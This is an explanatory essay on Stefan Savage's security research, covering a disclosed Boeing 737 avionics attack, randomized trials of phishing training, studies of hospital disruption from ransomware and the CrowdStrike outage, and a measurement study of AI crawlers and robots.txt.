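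Patringenaru (2026), in *Researchers Use a Physical Device to Take Over Electronics in a Boeing 737*, reports that Savage and Aaron Schulman, also of San Diego, led the team that developed an attack on the 737. Sam Crow, a former PhD student there, presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. The attacker plugs a small device into an unused maintenance port in an electronics bay that can be reached from the ground, which the researchers estimate takes less than a minute. The device then overrides the messages between the flight management computer, which controls the plane's path, and the cockpit unit pilots use to read and enter flight data.

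On a testbed of real 737 parts and software, the device rerouted a simulated flight. It also changed figures for weight, balance and temperature, which could make a takeoff unsafe, and hid some of these changes from the pilots' display. The researchers disclosed the problem to Boeing in 2020 and later confirmed their results in the company's laboratory. They have not tried the attack on an aircraft in service.

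According to the team, an attacker would need considerable planning and engineering skill, as well as access to a parked plane. Airports control that access carefully but, the researchers note, not always successfully. Ryan (2026), in *Researchers Demonstrate 60-Second 737 Avionics Attack*, adds that pilots could take manual control and that other cockpit displays would still show some correct information. Both safeguards depend on the pilots noticing that something is wrong.

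In its reply, Boeing did not dispute that the device works, but said it had reviewed the relevant designs and was confident that the aircraft's existing protections and operating environment significantly limit the risk of a real attack. Boeing had responded far more sharply in 2019, when the security company IOActive reported flaws in the Boeing 787. It said IOActive had examined only one part of the network, with "rudimentary tools" and no access to the larger system. Schneier (2019), in *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787*, wrote that he would bet money Boeing was wrong. The San Diego team's results are harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the team used real components and repeated the test in Boeing's laboratory. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how easily an attacker could reach the port, which can't be settled in a laboratory.

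Ryan's article reports no response from regulators or pilots' groups, but this type of risk was not new to them. Flying's *DHS Issues Warning On Cybersecurity In Light Aircraft* covers an earlier US government warning, which advised owners to guard physical access to their planes, and notes that regulators have long had their own security measures. The weakness is also not unique to the 737. In a separate simulator experiment, *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2024), researchers with access to the same type of bus replayed recorded terrain warnings during a simulated flight, which made a navigation display useless.

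### When an attack gets cheaper

In 2018 Savage said most drivers need not worry about someone hacking their brakes. He argued that the attack was too expensive and difficult for most people, that few people want to hurt others, and that those who do have "far cheaper and easier means". He conceded that the barrier to entry had fallen since 2010 and that more people knew how to carry out such attacks, although some brands had improved their security.

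The 737 device shows why the cost of developing an attack offers only temporary protection. Gizmodo's *Researchers Built a Coin-Sized Device That Can Hack a Boeing 737's Electronics* puts the price of the prototype at under $100, which covers the parts but not the years of work by specialists. Anyone who obtained a finished design could skip that work and would need only the parts and a minute beside the plane. The researchers have therefore kept some details private, including exactly which port they used, according to Tech Brew's *A $100 gadget researchers say could reroute a 737*.

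In AVweb's forum thread on Ryan's article, one reader also argued that attackers have easier means, pointing out that "you can tape a wrench to the intake in less than 10" seconds. This is the brake-line objection applied to aircraft, and it is a good one if the attacker only wants to damage a single plane. It is weaker when the electronic attack does something that crude sabotage can't, such as changing a plane's route in flight while hiding the change from the crew, or disabling the brakes of a thousand cars by telephone.

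The remaining factor is intent. A long period without attacks is real evidence that few people want to carry them out, and probably enough for a passenger deciding whether to fly. The researchers who studied the 737 all fly on these planes and expect to keep doing so. The evidence is less useful to a manufacturer, because intent can change much faster than an aircraft can. About 8,000 737s are in service, and the models the team studied make up more than 95% of the active fleet.

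Savage sees the lack of attackers as time to prepare. In 2016 he said the car industry had received enough warning to be in better shape by the time attacks became cheap enough to worry about. He takes the same view of the 737. "I would not sleep on this one," he said, and he thinks the aviation industry should plan to defend the aircraft.

How much time the industry needs depends on the defense. The team suggests removing or permanently blocking the unused port, adding software to detect the attack, better isolating the systems electrically and, eventually, authenticating the messages. Blocking the port looks quickest, although the same forum reader suspected mechanics still need the port. Authentication would remove the underlying weakness, but the reader doubted it was practical without changing the whole protocol or adding another layer of software.

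## Testing which defenses work, and what Savage has said about AI

In 2016, Savage told KPBS that the work that excited him most was evidence-based security, which means judging defenses by their measured effect on outcomes, as medical researchers judge treatments. Doctors can usually point to trials showing that a drug helps patients, but companies rarely have comparable evidence for the security courses they require staff to take. Savage said the field was mostly "guessing". He offered the campaign against spammers' merchant accounts as an exception. By his account, it had stopped sales of counterfeit Microsoft software for 18 months at very little cost.

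Defenses are harder to test than most drugs, partly because attackers respond to them. A defense that works in a trial may stop working once it is common, just as some sellers of pirated software learned to spot test purchases. Serious breaches are also rare at any one organization, so researchers count something more frequent, such as clicks on fake phishing emails, and have to assume that it tracks the real harm. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) names legal liability as one barrier to learning how cyberattacks affect patients.

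Savage also told Bigelow in 2011 that people rarely study how defenses affect an attacker's profits, because the work takes a lot of time and doesn't necessarily help anyone sell a product. The National Science Foundation has paid for some of this work by funding the Center for Evidence-based Security Research, where Savage's fellow principal investigators are Paxson and Damon McCoy, who led the *Priceless* study.

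### Does phishing training work?

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or installing malicious software. Many employers respond with a yearly security course and "embedded" training, in which they send employees fake phishing emails and show advice to anyone who clicks the link. The US health department recommends both for medium and large healthcare organizations.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, including Savage and Voelker, tested both at UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). The 19,789 full-time employees in the study, from nurses to accountants, each received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023.

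The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw training from the security company Proofpoint, either a static page or an interactive exercise with questions. For each format, one group got general advice and the other got advice about the email they had just clicked. The hospital also varied which emails people in each group received and in what order, so the team could separate the effect of the training from that of the email.

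The share of employees who clicked varied enormously from one email to the next, as these five of the ten show:

| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Trained groups, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.62% | 1.52–2.41% |
| Login problem | 3.44% | 0.97–1.27% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.25–9.32% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37–20.07% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85–31.99% |

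Across all ten emails, an average of about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. In a statistical model that adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks, trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking, with a plausible range of 5% to 14%. The training probably reduced clicking slightly, but the choice of email had a much larger effect.

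This is why the study needed a control group. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see the click rate fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues suggest that this may explain some earlier successes, because those studies compared a workforce's results with its own earlier results and had no untrained group.

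The yearly course did no better. Everyone had to take it, so the team compared employees by how recently they had finished it and found no significant difference in how often they clicked. Those more than a year past their last course did about as well as those who had taken it within the month. This comparison could not detect a benefit that never fades, but earlier studies had found that gains on security quizzes disappear within a few months.

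Embedded training helped so little partly because hardly anyone read it. Depending on the format, employees closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, and they completed only 24% of sessions overall. They finished repeat sessions about as often as first ones, so they weren't simply tired of seeing the training. It also reaches only the people who click. About 10% clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier emails.

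In the most hopeful result, employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who opened one without finishing. This may only be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But the exercises took more effort to finish, so finishing one may be a stronger sign of a careful person than finishing a static page. A trial that got everyone to finish would settle the question.

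In most laboratory studies, training helped volunteers recognize phishing, but some of those volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material. Randomized studies at real workplaces have been less favorable. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 company employees for 15 months and gave training to half of them. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), also by Lain and colleagues, found a small benefit from training, but emails that simply warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well. This suggests that the reminder mattered more than the lesson.

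Defenders could also object that the San Diego study counted clicks rather than stolen passwords, and that the error page may have taught the control group something too. The study also didn't check whether training made people report suspicious emails sooner. Ho and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations. The lack of data on reporting is probably the most serious, because a few fast reports can help an organization stop an attack aimed at thousands of people. The study also covered only one employer, although the other randomized workplace trials had broadly similar results.

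Ho and colleagues think an organization with limited money would probably do better spending it on technical measures, such as hardware login keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Their study didn't test those measures, so by the study's own standard, the measures still need a trial.

### Measuring the damage to hospitals

Researchers can't randomly assign hospitals to a cyberattack, so they study attacks that happen. On May 1, 2021, attackers infected a San Diego health system with four hospitals with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff and colleagues, including Savage, compared those weeks at two nearby uninfected emergency departments with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

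Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose from 1,741 in the four weeks before the attack to 2,354 during it. The number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360, and confirmed strokes from 22 to 47. The departments still got stroke patients to a scanner as quickly as before. The study did not measure deaths.

This comparison can't separate the attack's effects from those of other changes that spring, such as the season or the spread of infections. The ambulance figures are still fairly convincing, because ambulances were avoiding the attacked hospitals and arrivals next door fell back to 1,920 after the attack. Total visits are harder to interpret because they rose from 218 a day to 251, then fell only to 239. The attack may have added 33 visits a day or as few as 12, depending on whether the period before or after it is the better guide to normal.

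The second study examined a more sudden event, the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on July 19, 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Researchers in San Diego were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used those scans to see which systems stopped responding. As in the 2001 backscatter study, Savage and his co-authors could measure from outside what the victims had not disclosed.

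Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a detectable disruption immediately after the update. One set of scans, which checked the connections hospitals use to exchange patient records, found an average of 6 outages a day in the two weeks before the update, 128 on July 19 and 10.5 a day afterward. Most of the services in the broader scans recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

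This is stronger evidence of cause than the ransomware study's, because few other events could have disrupted hundreds of hospitals across the country within hours of the update. But the scans couldn't show whether any particular machine ran CrowdStrike's software, and they were even weaker evidence of harm to patients. The researchers examined 1,098 disrupted services by hand and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing medical images. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify, and staff may have been able to work around the rest.

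The scanning is about to expand. In October 2026 the university announced a federal award of up to $29.9 million to map the technology that hospitals depend on. According to UC San Diego Today's *UC San Diego Receives Major ARPA-H Award*, Savage, Voelker and Alex Snoeren lead the part of the project that will build the maps from internet data and update them automatically.

### Statements on AI, and a study of AI crawlers

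Savage has said little in public about AI. In 2011 Bigelow asked him about software for creating fake online personas to manipulate social media. Savage replied that fake identities were a normal part of undercover investigations, so the software did not fundamentally concern him. He was more interested in what would happen if someone used it to create millions of identities that interacted automatically, as people were coming to trust online identities more.

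In 2017, Bigelow asked Savage in *Security Sleuth Stefan Savage Wins MacArthur Grant* whether AI could help with cybersecurity. Savage said it was "an open question" whether AI would save us or hurt us, because the power of automated learning "cuts both ways". Bigelow also asked whether there would ever be a way to tell the authentic from the fake online. Savage didn't think there was an easy way, because checking a claim takes research, which is expensive. He thought software could probably catch crude misinformation, or a single story that spread unusually fast. Beyond that, the best he hoped for was to make it hard for one person to mislead millions.

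In both interviews, Savage worried less about one convincing fake than that people could produce or spread fakes in huge numbers. He co-taught a graduate course on information manipulation in early 2023, according to his home page.

Savage's main published work on AI is a measurement study of who can stop AI companies from copying a website. These companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that visit and download web pages. A site's owner can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. Savage had noticed similar unenforced norms in internet protocols in 1999.

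In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues began with 40,455 consistently popular websites. After OpenAI announced the names of its crawlers in August 2023, the share of sites that shut out at least one AI crawler rose quickly, to 12–14% of the very largest and 8–10% of the others. But by October 2024, 484 sites had dropped their restrictions on OpenAI's GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with the company.

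Individual artists had much less control. In a survey of 203 artists, more than 97% wanted a way to block crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The team recruited them through artists' networks, so people already worried about AI were probably overrepresented. It also examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of which used one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt, and none of them had. Squarespace offered a button to turn away AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists using Squarespace had used it.

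To see whether crawlers obeyed, the team set up two websites whose robots.txt files barred them and recorded visits for six months, until March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed the file, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta. ByteDance's crawler read the file and ignored it. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file, although it obeyed in a separate test. The team also tested 23 crawlers that outside developers run for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never read the file, and only one reliably obeyed it.

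The results for the big companies may be too favorable, because the team recognized crawlers by their names and addresses and would have missed any crawler disguised as an ordinary web browser.

A site can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler, which doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. At least 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites did this to two of Anthropic's crawlers. But Google uses the same crawler for search and for AI training, so a site whose owner blocks it may disappear from search results. The owner can instead add a line to robots.txt asking Google not to train on the pages, but this again relies on Google to honor the request.

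Liu and colleagues discuss the unsettled copyright law around training data but don't propose a general policy for AI. The CrowdStrike study adds only that language models might help identify hospital services. Savage does not appear to have set out a detailed position on AI governance or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

His method still suggests how to think about AI-enabled attacks, although this application of it is not his stated view. The first step is to ask which of an attacker's costs AI lowers. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning is not a measurement, and some of the signatories sell defenses. Phishing is a plausible example, because the San Diego results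 show how much depends on the email. If AI makes it cheap to work out what a particular workforce will click on, attackers could replace emails that fool 2% of people with ones that fool 30%, an increase that would far outweigh the benefit of training. AI would save less on hijacked computers, which Savage said in 2011 already sold for $100 per thousand in the United States. Getting paid may remain as hard as it was. A seller of counterfeit goods still needs a bank to accept card payments, and a thief with a large sum in cryptocurrency has to convert it into ordinary money. That could change if AI-generated identities make it easier to open accounts, which researchers could check by tracking what criminals pay for those accounts.
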